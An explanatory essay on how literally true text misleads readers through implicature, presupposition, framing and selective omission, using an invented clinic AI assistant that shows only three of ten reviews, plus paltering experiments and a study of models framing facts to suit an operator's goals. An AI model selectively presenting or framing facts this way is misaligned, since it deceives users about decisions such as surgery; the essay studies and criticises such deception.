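# How literally true AI-generated text can steer a reader's interpretation, and when that is manipulation

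## What a text says and what a reader takes from it

A text can mislead its reader without containing a false sentence. The writer chooses which facts to include, how to order them and which small words to join them with, and readers draw conclusions from those choices as well as from the facts. Pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the words state, explains how this happens, and philosophers who study manipulation consider when it is wrong. Both fields developed through the study of human speakers, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, now also write summaries, advice and sales copy, often under instructions that the reader cannot see.

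In an invented case, a clinic has ten reviews of a surgical procedure from former patients, three favourable and seven unfavourable. A prospective patient asks the clinic's AI assistant what people thought of the procedure. The assistant shows her only the three favourable reviews and adds, "Recovery is slow, but the results last." It could have written, "The results last, but recovery is slow." Everything in the reply is accurate, since the reviews are genuine, recovery does take a long time, and the improvement is permanent where the procedure works. But the patient comes away believing that most people were pleased and that the results are worth the slow recovery.

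### Literal content, implicature, presupposition and framing

The literal content of a sentence is what it states, given the meanings of its words and what they refer to. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) illustrates this with "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but not the context can tell that some male person or animal either cannot shake off a bad habit or has part of his body caught in a tool. To know exactly what was said, a listener also needs to know who "he" is, when the sentence was spoken and which meaning of "vice" the speaker intended. The clinic's sentence states that recovery is slow and that the results last. Reversing its two halves or replacing "but" with "and" leaves that content unchanged.

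When people call a text literally true, they have checked what it explicitly states. Most tests of AI systems check the same thing. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception by language models. All 50 tested for made-up content, but only three touched on what they call pragmatic distortion, meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature.

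An implicature is something a reader infers that the writer meant but did not state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." Barb has not said that she will stay away, but Alan will understand her to mean it. If she does have to work but plans to go to the party anyway, she has misled him without lying. She could also cancel the implicature, which means withdrawing it without contradicting herself, by adding that she might get away early. The clinic's three reviews work in the same way. Because they answer a question about what patients thought, they imply that patients were pleased on the whole, although no sentence in the reply states this.

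Some implicatures depend on a particular word. Grice's example was "therefore". Someone who calls a man "an Englishman" and "therefore, brave" implies that his bravery follows from his nationality, without quite saying so. The encyclopedia lists "but" and "even" among such words. They are procedural cues, which guide how a reader processes information rather than adding any.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. "John has stopped drinking" asserts that John does not drink now and presupposes that he used to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) entry lists many expressions that carry presuppositions, including phrases beginning with "the", which presuppose that the thing described exists. The clinic's phrase "the results" presupposes that there are results. A standard test is whether the presupposition remains when the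 sentence is denied or turned into a question. "The results don't last" and "Do the results last?" both still presuppose that the procedure had results. Barb's hint fails this test, since "I don't have to work" no longer suggests that she will miss the party.

*Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul, 2021) argues that hearers do not focus on presupposed content. They test the main claim for consistency with what they already know, and accept the presupposition unless it clashes badly with something. The prospective patient is likely to wonder whether the results last. She is less likely to wonder whether she will have any results, which is the better question if some of the seven unhappy reviewers saw no improvement.

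Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that makes one judgement of them more likely. A salesman who describes a bill of $8,900 as "just $8,900" can make it seem smaller without changing the amount. The two versions of the clinic's sentence differ only in framing, because they contain the same facts and only the choice of which comes last changes. Framing is harder to identify than an implicature or a presupposition, either of which a reader could write out as a further claim and then dispute. Putting the lasting results at the end adds no such claim, but it changes how much weight each fact gets. Leaving out seven reviews is not framing in this sense, since it gives the patient fewer facts to weigh. If somebody at the clinic arranged the reply to give a false impression, the whole reply would be paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

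### How a reader gets from the words to an implicature

Grice observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. Under his cooperative principle, each speaker should contribute what the conversation's shared purpose requires at that point. He sorted the more specific expectations, which he called maxims, into four groups and gave a comparison from everyday life for each.

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A person helping to mend a car who needs to hand over four screws does not hand over two or six.
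- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- **Relation:** be relevant. Somebody mixing a cake has no use at that moment for a good book, or even for an oven cloth.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. A helper should make it plain what he is doing and get on with it.

Listeners rely on these expectations to fill in what a speaker leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut or had no petrol. The driver therefore concludes that the garage is probably open, though the passer-by hasn't said so.

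Grice also set out the general pattern of reasoning behind such conclusions. Applied to the clinic, the patient's version would run roughly as follows.

1. I asked what patients thought, and the reply consists of three favourable reviews.
2. I have no reason to think that the writer is not trying to answer my question properly.
3. Three favourable reviews would be a proper answer only if they gave a fair picture of what patients said.
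4. The writer knows that I can see this, and has done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
5. So the writer wants me to think, or is at least willing to let me think, that patients were mostly pleased.

Grice required that a reader who grasps an implicature by intuition could in principle replace the intuition with an argument of this kind. Hardly anyone goes through these steps consciously, and Grice did not claim that they do.

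In the clinic's case the argument fails because the reply breaks the maxim of Quantity and gives no sign of having done so. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead, whereas one who flouts a maxim breaks it so openly that the listener looks for a further meaning. His best-known example of flouting is a reference letter for a philosophy post that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance at tutorials. The letter does not mislead an experienced reader, who knows what it ought to contain, sees the gap and concludes that the candidate is weak. The prospective patient, however, does not know that ten reviews exist, so she cannot see that seven are missing.

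Critics have found two weaknesses in the theory that bear on this case. One is that it assumes speakers cooperate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many conversations are between people with opposed aims, and implicatures arise in those too. Its example is a defendant who, asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." The jurors understand what he is suggesting whether or not they trust him. A patient who remembers that the clinic wants her business has a reason to reject the second step above, but she will still see what the reviews suggest and have to make a deliberate effort to discount it.

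The other weakness is that the pattern produces too many conclusions. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do. By the same reasoning, it should also suggest that it is false that several do, since "several" would have been more informative too, but nobody takes it that way. Three favourable reviews could support the conclusion that most patients were pleased, that none complained or that only three people wrote in. Grice's steps show how a reader could justify an inference, but they do not predict very well which one she will draw, so finding that out requires testing actual readers.

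The steps also assume that the writer knows the reader's reasoning and has an attitude towards it. When software wrote the reply, it is an open question whether anything has that knowledge and attitude.

### How a language model arrives at one wording

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on all the text so far, including its instructions, the user's question and what it has already written. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model first learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, so phrases common in brochures become more likely when the text begins to resemble a brochure. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which makes the kinds of answer that raters prefer more likely. Shi and colleagues note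 that this can reward agreement with the user over accuracy, and raters might also prefer a sentence that ends on good news. The operator, the business that deploys the model, also supplies standing instructions in the system message, which the user may never see. Any of these influences can favour one true wording over another. "Recovery is slow, but the results last" might come from brochures in the training data, from raters' preferences or from a clinic's request for more bookings, and the wording would be the same in each case.

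Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested the operator's influence directly in *JANUS*. In each of 160 invented scenarios, they gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. They ran every request twice, once with a neutral system message and once with a message that gave the model a role and stated the institution's goal, such as higher enrolment, but not how to achieve it. The models seldom dropped facts because of the goal, but they tended to mention favourable facts earlier and to word the evidence in terms that suited the institution.

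This makes the clinic's choice of wording a more typical risk than its suppression of seven reviews, at least for a model that has only six facts to report. The result might differ for a model choosing reviews from a larger collection. The study also measured the order of facts across a whole summary, not the order of two halves around a "but". It measured only texts, so it doesn't show how much the changes would influence a reader.

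### Three separate questions

People often confuse three questions about a reply like the clinic's: whether it misleads, whether its influence is covert, and whether it is manipulation. Answering one does not settle the others. A text misleads when its net impression, the overall belief it leaves in an ordinary reader, is false. Influence is covert when the reader does not have in mind, in a form she could report or question, the cue affecting her, its effect or its purpose. Manipulation is a wrongful or defective kind of influence on belief or choice, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

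A text can mislead without being covert or manipulative. Suppose a caller asks a clinic where to park, and the receptionist says there is a car park across the road. He reasons that she wouldn't mention it if it were closed, and drives there. It closed that morning for repairs, which she had no way of knowing. Her true statement gave him a false belief, but he knew what he was inferring and why, and she did him no wrong. Reboul makes the general point that misleading, unlike lying, can be involuntary.

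Influence can also be covert but harmless. The clinic writes to a patient, "Could you return the form by Friday?" This is literally a question about whether she is able to, but she reads it as a request and posts the form without noticing that she has inferred anything. She has understood the letter correctly, and nobody has taken advantage of her. People process conversational implicatures all the time and are mostly unaware of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry. If every unnoticed inference counted as manipulation, nearly all conversation would be manipulative.

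The remaining combination is manipulation that involves nothing false or hidden. For example, a man tells his sister that he will stop visiting her if she refuses an operation. He means it, she believes him, and she can see what he is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* entry lists emotional blackmail, such as threatening to withdraw friendship or to sulk, among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation, though it notes that not everyone will accept every item on its list. Philosophers who hold that manipulation is always hidden would have to describe the brother's threat as another kind of pressure.

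The clinic's reply misleads the patient, since seven of the ten reviewers were unhappy and she believes most were happy. Part of its influence is covert, because she cannot take account of reviews she does not know exist. Whether the reply is manipulation depends on which definition is right, and perhaps on what the clinic told the assistant to do. The answers change if the assistant shows her all ten reviews and keeps only its closing sentence. She then has the facts and may well judge them correctly, but the order of that sentence's two halves could still affect how much weight she gives the slow recovery, perhaps without her noticing.

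## Misleading people with true sentences

If the clinic's manager has read all ten reviews and sets up the assistant to show only the three good ones, the manager is paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) opens with Bill Clinton's reply in January 1998 to a television interviewer who asked about Monica Lewinsky: "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true, but many viewers took him to mean that there had never been one.

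### Lying, withholding and honest error

A liar says something false to deceive. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) gives the example of a person who knows little about statistics. If she says "I'm an expert on statistics," she is lying. If she has appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel and says that instead, she is using a truth to produce the same false belief. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but a speaker has misled someone only if that person ends up with a false belief.

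Unlike withholding the truth, paltering is active. If the patient had said that most people must have been pleased, and the clinic had not corrected this, the clinic would have withheld the truth without paltering. Rogers and colleagues point out that withholding deceives only someone who already holds the false belief or fails to ask the right question. A palterer can create the false belief, even in someone who does ask. Paltering often includes withholding, as when the clinic uses three reviews to persuade the patient and hides the other seven.

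An honest error can produce the same text. If a member of staff had saved the seven unfavourable reviews in a folder that the assistant could not open, and nobody had noticed, the patient would have read the same reply and formed the same false belief, but nobody would have paltered. Paltering depends on what somebody knew and intended, which a reader cannot determine from the words alone.

A writer who doesn't care whether an implication is true falls between paltering and honest error. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes bullshit as speech that hides the speaker's indifference to the truth, and Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, extends this account to implicature. An advertiser might state only facts without believing or disbelieving what they suggest. Webber thinks people should judge this as harshly as deliberate misleading, because in both cases the speaker only pretends to be informative.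 A marketing team that asked for "three good reviews" without looking at the others would fall into this group.

### How saying less gets past a listener's guard

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, which it calls epistemic vigilance. The paper compares this vigilance to the way pedestrians behave on a crowded street. They trust one another enough to pass at close quarters, but each monitors, mostly unconsciously, where the others are heading and becomes more alert when someone behaves oddly. Listeners similarly assess whether a speaker is honest and competent, and whether the message fits what they already know.

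Some psychologists think people are less vigilant than this. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true, as if people believe first and check afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. A patient considering surgery has a lot at stake, so she will probably be on her guard.

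Her guard does not help much, because she is watching for false statements. The three reviews contradict nothing she knows, and she has never caught the clinic in a lie. *Truthfully Misleading* attributes the success of such deception to underinformative statements, which are true but say less than the speaker could have said. In Reboul's example, someone asks whether Peter has finished his homework and hears, "Well, he has done some exercises." As with "Some athletes smoke", the listener assumes that the speaker would have said "all" if it were true, and concludes that Peter has not finished. If he has, the true answer has misled the listener.

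The same reasoning applies to lists. If someone asks who came to a birthday party and the answer is "John and Paul", the listener will assume nobody else came. It also applies to answers that avoid the question. In a court case that Reboul quotes, a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and the witness replied that "the company" had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal one.

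An underinformative speaker also has two excuses, though people may not accept them. She can say that she never stated the false part, and that she said all she knew. Reboul contrasts the witness with Jérôme Cahuzac, the French budget minister who told parliament in 2012 that he had never had a foreign account. He had several, and since he had denied it outright, he could not claim that people had misunderstood him. The clinic had all ten reviews, so it could use only the first excuse.

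Reboul suggests that people may also find a falsehood more convincing when they infer it, because they prefer conclusions they have reached themselves to ones others give them. But speakers are more persuasive when they commit firmly to a claim, and a speaker who only implies something has not committed to it. Reboul cites experiments in which people trusted confident advisers more than hesitant ones, and others in which they punished a speaker less for implying something false than for asserting it. She calls the evidence meagre. None of these experiments compared how well a lie and a misleading truth persuade, but Rogers and colleagues did make that comparison.

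### Experiments on paltering

In a face-to-face negotiation, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students play a landowner selling a property. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The students knew that the buyer ran a housing company, but not that he planned to build commercially. Each student asked the buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, whether he would use the land commercially. Depending on the group, the buyer told the truth, lied that he would build housing, or paltered with statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

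| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 30 sellers, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, it leaves little doubt that a true statement can badly mislead someone who has asked a direct question and has money at stake.

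In a later experiment, 98 pairs of participants negotiated by online chat. The researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Of the sellers facing a buyer told to palter, 83% wrongly believed that he planned housing, against 38% of the others. Among buyers who reached a deal, those told to palter made $1.6 million more than those told to be honest. But they failed to reach a deal in 15% of negotiations, against 2% for the honest group, and the profit advantage disappeared once the researchers counted these failures ($10.6 million against $10.5 million).

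People seem more comfortable paltering, or misleading others with true statements, than lying. In an online experiment, 550 people imagined that they were selling a car that had twice failed to start and that a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or lie, and the other could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Lying gave an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60% and telling the truth 30%. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71% of those who could palter did, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

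A survey of 184 executives points the same way, with 52% reporting that they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% that they lied. These figures call for more caution than the experiments. Other researchers have questioned the data in several papers by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote this one, and her co-authors have since recorded who collected the data for their work with her. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say that she helped collect the data for the survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth says he doesn't know.

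Palterers rated their own honesty higher than their targets did. In the online negotiation, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. In a separate experiment with 155 people, trust in a buyer averaged 3.54 out of 7 if he had been honest, 2.54 if he had paltered and 2.18 if he had lied, and the difference between paltering and lying was not significant. These results are in tension with the studies Reboul cites, in which people judged speakers less harshly if they had only implied a falsehood. One likely reason is that Rogers and colleagues told participants that the buyer had known the truth all along, and an excuse is less effective when the listener has little doubt that the speaker meant to deceive.

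In these experiments, the researchers chose the palters and always revealed them. In ordinary life, a palterer picks the moment and the wording, and the other person may never find out, so the reputational damage they measured might seldom occur.

### The clinic's reviews as a calculation

A short calculation shows where the patient goes wrong. Suppose she starts out thinking the clinic is equally likely to be good or poor, and that each review is independently favourable with probability 0.8 if the clinic is good and 0.3 if it is poor. Since her starting odds are even, she can apply Bayes' rule by dividing the probability of what she has learned if the clinic is good by the sum of its probabilities if the clinic is good and if it is poor.

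What she learns from the reviews depends on how she thinks the clinic chose them. A trusting reader assumes the clinic chose them at random. All three would then be favourable with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 at a good clinic and 0.3³ = 0.027 at a poor one. If she initially thought the clinic was equally likely to be good or poor, the probability that it is good rises to 0.512 / 0.539, or about 0.95.

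A wary reader knows that the clinic picked three favourable reviews out of ten, so she learns only that at least three of the ten are favourable. That is almost certain at a good clinic, but also quite likely (probability 0.617) at a poor one. A fully sceptical reader assumes that the clinic showed every favourable review it had, so she concludes that there are exactly three, which would hardly ever happen at a good clinic.

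| Reader | What she takes the reply to show | Probability if the clinic is good | Probability if it is poor | Her belief that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Three random reviews were all favourable | 0.512 | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| Wary | At least three of ten are favourable | 0.9999 | 0.617 | 0.62 |
| Fully sceptical | Exactly three of ten are favourable | 0.0008 | 0.267 | 0.003 |

All three readers saw the same genuine reviews and did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree because each has a different idea of how the reviews reached her, and the trusting reader's idea is wrong. Checking the reviews for accuracy would not correct her mistake.

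If a reader thinks a random draw and a hand-picked selection are equally likely, her belief should be about 0.70. Seeing three good reviews should also raise her probability of hand-picking from 50% to 75%, because a clinic that picks its reviews can nearly always find three good ones, whereas a random draw will often include a bad one. If the clinic had chosen its three from 20 reviews, the wary reader's belief would be only 0.51, hardly different from where she started. A writer with more material to choose from can support almost any impression with true examples, and a language model can search a large collection in seconds.

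### Listeners who expect bias

Formal models of pragmatics treat the listener's idea of the speaker in much the same way. In what linguists call rational speech act models, a listener who hears an utterance judges each possible state of the world by multiplying two numbers, which are how likely that state was beforehand and how likely this speaker would be to choose this utterance if that state were real. For a cooperative speaker of the kind Grice described, the second number is high when the utterance would give the listener an accurate belief. To model a biased speaker, a theorist can score each true utterance as

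(1 − *b*) × accuracy + *b* × persuasion,

where accuracy measures how close the utterance would bring a listener to the truth, persuasion measures how far it would move her towards the belief the speaker wants, and *b* runs from 0 for a purely cooperative speaker to 1 for a pure persuader. The speaker then favours utterances with high scores.

Paltering works when the listener underestimates *b*. If her estimate is high enough, weak praise can count against the speaker's case, because a speaker with something better to say would have said it. Experienced readers reason this way about Grice's reference letter.

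In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie will disclose everything. Suppose everyone knows that each clinic has ten reviews and can show any of them at no cost. A clinic with ten favourable reviews will show all ten to stand out. Patients can then infer that a clinic showing fewer doesn't have ten, so a clinic with nine should show all nine, and so on down to the clinic with one. A patient who follows this reasoning will take three favourable reviews to mean that the clinic has exactly three, like the fully sceptical reader in the table, so the clinic gains nothing by hiding the other seven.

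Ordinary readers seldom meet these conditions. The patient doesn't know how many reviews exist, and she may not realise that the assistant serves the clinic's interests. Honest writers also leave things out, to keep a text short or because they don't have the information, so an omission is not reliable evidence of bad news. This lets a palterer use ignorance as an excuse.

She would also have to follow the reasoning to its conclusion. In the face-to-face negotiation, a fully sceptical seller would have noticed that the buyer answered a question about his plans by talking about his past, and would have assumed the worst, that he planned to build commercially. Only 8% of sellers drew that conclusion. The rest had some excuse, since they knew he ran a housing company, but they also had reason to be suspicious, since they were bargaining against him for money. Someone asking a helpful-looking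 assistant for information has less reason to be suspicious.

### Is misleading any better than lying?

Judith tries her brother Quentin's cake and finds it disgusting. She tells him, "This is the best dessert I've had all week", which is true because the only other one was a burnt baking experiment. Berstler (2019) uses this story in *What's the Good of Language?* to raise a puzzle. Many people feel that what Judith did is less bad than lying, even though she deliberately used words to give Quentin the same false belief a lie would have.

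Some philosophers reject the feeling that misleading is better than lying. Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that, other things being equal, it is no better except in certain special contexts. Maitra notes in *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said* (2013), a review of Saul's book on the subject, that the witness box is one such exception. Leth's *Lying and Misleading in Context* (2022) finds no moral basis for the distinction where speakers use truths to produce false beliefs. The clinic example supports this view. If the assistant had written the false sentence "Most patients were pleased", the patient would have held the same false belief and faced the same operation, and the manager's purpose would have been the same.

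The traditional defence of the distinction between lying and misleading appeals to responsibility. Jonathan Adler, in a 1997 article that Berstler quotes, describes the idea as Kantian. People are rational and autonomous, so they are responsible for their own inferences, and a misleading truth deceives only someone who draws an inference from it. Webber answers that listeners have little choice, because conversation obliges them to assume that the speaker is cooperating. Berstler adds that Quentin correctly works out what Judith means. His mistake is to trust her, and he would make the same mistake if she lied.

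A deceiver would not be excused because the victim was partly responsible. Berstler imagines someone who covers a dangerous building site with warning signs because she knows a contrary neighbour will ignore them and get hurt. The neighbour is partly to blame for her own broken leg, but the person who lured her there is no less guilty.

Webber has a better argument for treating lies more severely, which is that lying does more damage to a speaker's credibility. If a community catches someone misleading, it can no longer rely on what he implies, but it can still rely on what he states. If it catches him lying, it can rely on neither, because an implicature is only as trustworthy as the statement that carries it. In a British television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard evaded it each time, which exposed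 his attempt to mislead but also suggested that he was unwilling to lie. People can still get information from such a speaker by asking direct questions. The clinic's patient could ask whether there were any unfavourable reviews, and an assistant that never stated falsehoods would have to admit that there were or visibly avoid answering.

This remedy works only if the patient suspects something, and a good palter is designed to prevent suspicion. Berstler also doubts that one liar's loss of credibility matters much in a language community of millions. That objection is weaker for an assistant that millions of people consult, since they would all lose a source if it lost credibility.

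Berstler's own defence of the distinction rests on fairness. Following the philosopher David Lewis, she holds that words have their meanings because speakers keep to a convention of asserting a sentence only if they believe what it means, and listeners generally trust them to do so. A liar benefits from this convention without doing her share to maintain it. Judith believes the sentence she utters, so she keeps to the convention. She wrongs Quentin but does not cheat other speakers of the language. Berstler claims only that there is always one extra reason not to lie.

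Viebahn (2022), in *Lying, Misleading, and Fairness*, objects that some lies do not involve this unfairness and that fairness is not the only moral difference between lying and misleading. Haas (2023), in *The Wrong of Lying and The Good of Language*, criticizes the theory of meaning behind Berstler's argument. Rees (2014), in *Better Lie!*, argues, contrary to Berstler, that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means as well as her trust in what he says. Berstler replies that liars exploit the same cooperative trust, since people believe a liar partly because they assume he is cooperating.

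The arguments from credibility and fairness give the clinic some reason to prefer its three genuine reviews to a lie. But they compare lying and misleading with all else equal, so they don't make misleading acceptable. The difference they identify is also small compared with the harm of choosing surgery because of a false belief. Webber himself says that careless medical advice is worse than a lie told to keep a party secret. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, complains that philosophers have focused so much on the contrast between lying and misleading that they have overlooked dishonest speech as a distinct moral category. If the manager chose those reviews to deceive the patient, he was dishonest with her, whether or not he lied.

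## Words that guide interpretation without adding facts

After the clinic's assistant shows the patient all ten reviews, the wording of its closing sentence, "Recovery is slow, but the results last," could still sway her judgement. Relevance theory, an account of communication that Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed in the 1980s as an alternative to Grice's maxims, explains how a word like "but" can affect interpretation without adding facts.

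### Concepts and instructions

According to relevance theory, a reader chooses the background assumptions for interpreting a sentence as she reads it. She starts with those that come to mind most easily, combines them with the sentence, and adds others only if the result does not yet seem worth the effort. When the patient reads "The results last," she may think of before-and-after photographs well before she thinks of infection rates. If the photographs are enough to make sense of the sentence, she will probably stop there.

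In 1987 the linguist Diane Blakemore argued that some words serve mainly to guide the reader's interpretation. Most words have conceptual meaning. "Surgeon", for example, adds the idea of a surgeon to what a sentence states. Other words have procedural meaning, which guides how the reader uses the ideas she already has. Blakemore's example was "Ben can open Tom's safe. He knows the combination." Adding "so" or "after all" before the second sentence changes how the reader connects the two facts about Ben, but not the facts themselves. With "so", his ability to open the safe is evidence that he knows the combination. With "after all", his knowing the combination is the reason to believe he can open the safe.

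Where Grice had found a further, unstated claim behind words such as "therefore", Blakemore put an instruction.

Wilson and Sperber added in 1993 that whether a word encodes a concept or a procedure (an instruction for interpreting the sentence) is a separate question from whether it affects the sentence's truth. "She" encodes an instruction to find a particular female, and whom the reader finds affects whether the sentence is true. "Frankly" encodes a concept, but the truth of "Frankly, the surgeon is careless" depends only on the surgeon. "But" and "so" encode instructions that don't affect truth, so a fact-checker has no reason to look at them.

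### Five cues

In her later account, from 2002, Blakemore says that "but" leads the reader to use what follows to contradict and discard an assumption she might otherwise hold. In "Recovery is slow, but the results last", the slow recovery suggests that the operation may not be worth having, and the second half leads the patient to drop that thought. In "The results last, but recovery is slow", the lasting results suggest that she should go ahead, and the slow recovery counts against it. The French linguists Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot described the same pattern as an argument whose second half sets its direction. "But" only guides the reader, however, and a patient who must be back at work on Monday may read the first version and still decide that the slow recovery matters more.

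The word "so" marks what follows as a conclusion. "The surgeon has done 900 of these operations. Her patients recover quickly" states two facts. Joining the sentences with "so" leads the reader to supply the premise that practice shortens recovery. If both facts are true but her patients recover quickly because most of them are young, the joined sentence still states no false fact, at least if Grice was right that words like "so" add nothing to what is said.

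Adding "even" to "Patients over 70 were walking within a week" signals that this group was the least likely to manage it. A reader who sees "Even patients over 70 were walking within a week" therefore concludes that younger patients do at least as well, though neither sentence mentions them.

The definite article, "the", implies that the reader can identify the thing it refers to. "The clinic has fixed a fault in its sterilising unit" leaves open whether there were other faults. "The clinic has fixed the fault in its sterilising unit" suggests that there was only one and that people already know about it. Both sentences are true if there was exactly one fault and the clinic has fixed it. If there were several, philosophers disagree about whether the second sentence is false or merely inappropriate.

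When a listener quietly accepts a new presupposition, linguists call it accommodation. Deigan (2022), in *Stupefying*, points out that this can happen even when the main point remains unresolved. Someone who hears "Has Mary stopped smoking?" may not know the answer but still come to believe that Mary smoked.

**Apparently** in "Two patients apparently needed a second operation" signals that the writer is relying on indirect evidence, so the reader holds the claim less firmly. A clinic that attached the word only to bad news could make that news seem less certain without denying it. This is the least clear of the five cases, because some linguists think evidential adverbs express concepts, and the word may also affect whether the sentence is true. If the records suggested that the patients needed a second operation but they didn't, the sentence would be false without "apparently" and arguably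 true with it. If they did need one, both versions would be true.

How firmly a writer commits to a claim may also affect how well people remember it. *Relevance in mind* (Wharton, Maillat and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments in which Kira Boulat and Didier Maillat varied the strength of what participants read. They found that this strength correlated with how accurately participants later recalled the material.

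### Can a reader inspect the instruction?

Wilson and Sperber also claimed that people can bring concepts to consciousness but not procedures. They compared the procedures behind connectives to the computations behind grammar, which people can't observe in themselves. This would explain why most people can define "surgeon" but tend to give examples of use when asked what "but" means.

If the claim is right, it seems that a reader could never examine how "but" had affected her interpretation. Any influence through the word would then be inherently covert, and neither warnings nor practice would help.

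The consequence does not follow, because people can be aware of what goes into a mental process and what comes out of it without observing the process itself. A woman cannot observe how she recognises her sister's face, but she knows whom she has recognised and can say that a new haircut confused her for a moment. Similarly, the patient can see the word "but" on the screen and say roughly how she understood it: "They're telling me the slow recovery doesn't matter much." She can swap the halves of the sentence and notice that it now sounds discouraging. People challenge such words in ordinary conversation, as when someone replies, "What do you mean, *even* George?" Lawyers also object to questions that assume facts nobody has established.

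Wilson and Sperber's claim concerns only the computation between the cue and its effect, so it does not imply that the influence is covert. It also fits "she" poorly, because the word encodes a procedure on their own account, yet most speakers can explain it easily.

But a reader may not notice a cue even when she could. The philosopher Rae Langton, whom Deigan quotes, observes that when someone says "Even George could win", the listener attends to whether George could win and hardly at all to "even" or to the suggestion that he is a weak candidate. When a reader explains how the word affected her, she may also be making a reasonable guess about herself rather than remembering what happened. Finding out how often readers notice such cues requires tests of awareness, not just a theory of word meaning.

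### Experiments on small grammatical changes

Some experiments measure only how people process these words. *Adjustment, mismatches and accommodation of procedural and conceptual meaning* reports studies in Spanish that compared utterances with and without a connective. The studies also compared connectives that fit the surrounding content with ones that clashed with it. The results support the idea that connectives give readers instructions, but a connective can change how people process a text without changing what they believe. Experiments on articles and verbs come closer to measuring effects on belief.

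Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed 100 students a short film of an accident involving several cars, then gave them a 22-item questionnaire (Loftus, 1975). Six of the questions, three about things in the film and three about things not in it, began "Did you see a" for half the students, as in "Did you see a broken headlight?", and "Did you see the" for the other half. When an object had not been in the film, students wrongly answered yes 15% of the time after "the" and 7% of the time after "a".

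The error rate doubled, but most students resisted the suggestion. Each group gave about 150 answers about absent objects, so the difference was roughly a dozen mistakes. The word "the" may have changed what students were willing to report rather than what they remembered. An unsure student could reasonably take "the broken headlight" as a hint from someone who had watched the film more carefully.

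In another experiment, Loftus asked 75 students how fast a white sports car in a film was going "when it passed the barn" and asked another 75 the same question without mentioning a barn. The film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the second. The misleading question asserted nothing false, but it presupposed that there was a barn. The result shows that a presupposition can affect what people report a week later, but it doesn't show that the false detail overwrote a memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that people in such experiments may fill a gap in their memory with what the questioner told them.

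Readers are probably less likely to question a presupposed detail when it fits what they already believe. Wharton and colleagues describe a study by Magali Mari and Misha-Laura Müller on definite and indefinite descriptions, in which information that contradicted a stereotype about nationality took readers significantly more effort than information that confirmed it.

In a 2010 study by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, participants read one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. One said that a diner, Mrs Smith, "toppled the candle", and the other said that she was sitting at the table when "the candle toppled". The first wording is agentive, meaning that it presents a person as doing something. Participants learned that the damage came to $1,500. Those who read the agentive version blamed Mrs Smith more and said she should pay about $935 on average, compared with about $690 among those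 who read the other version.

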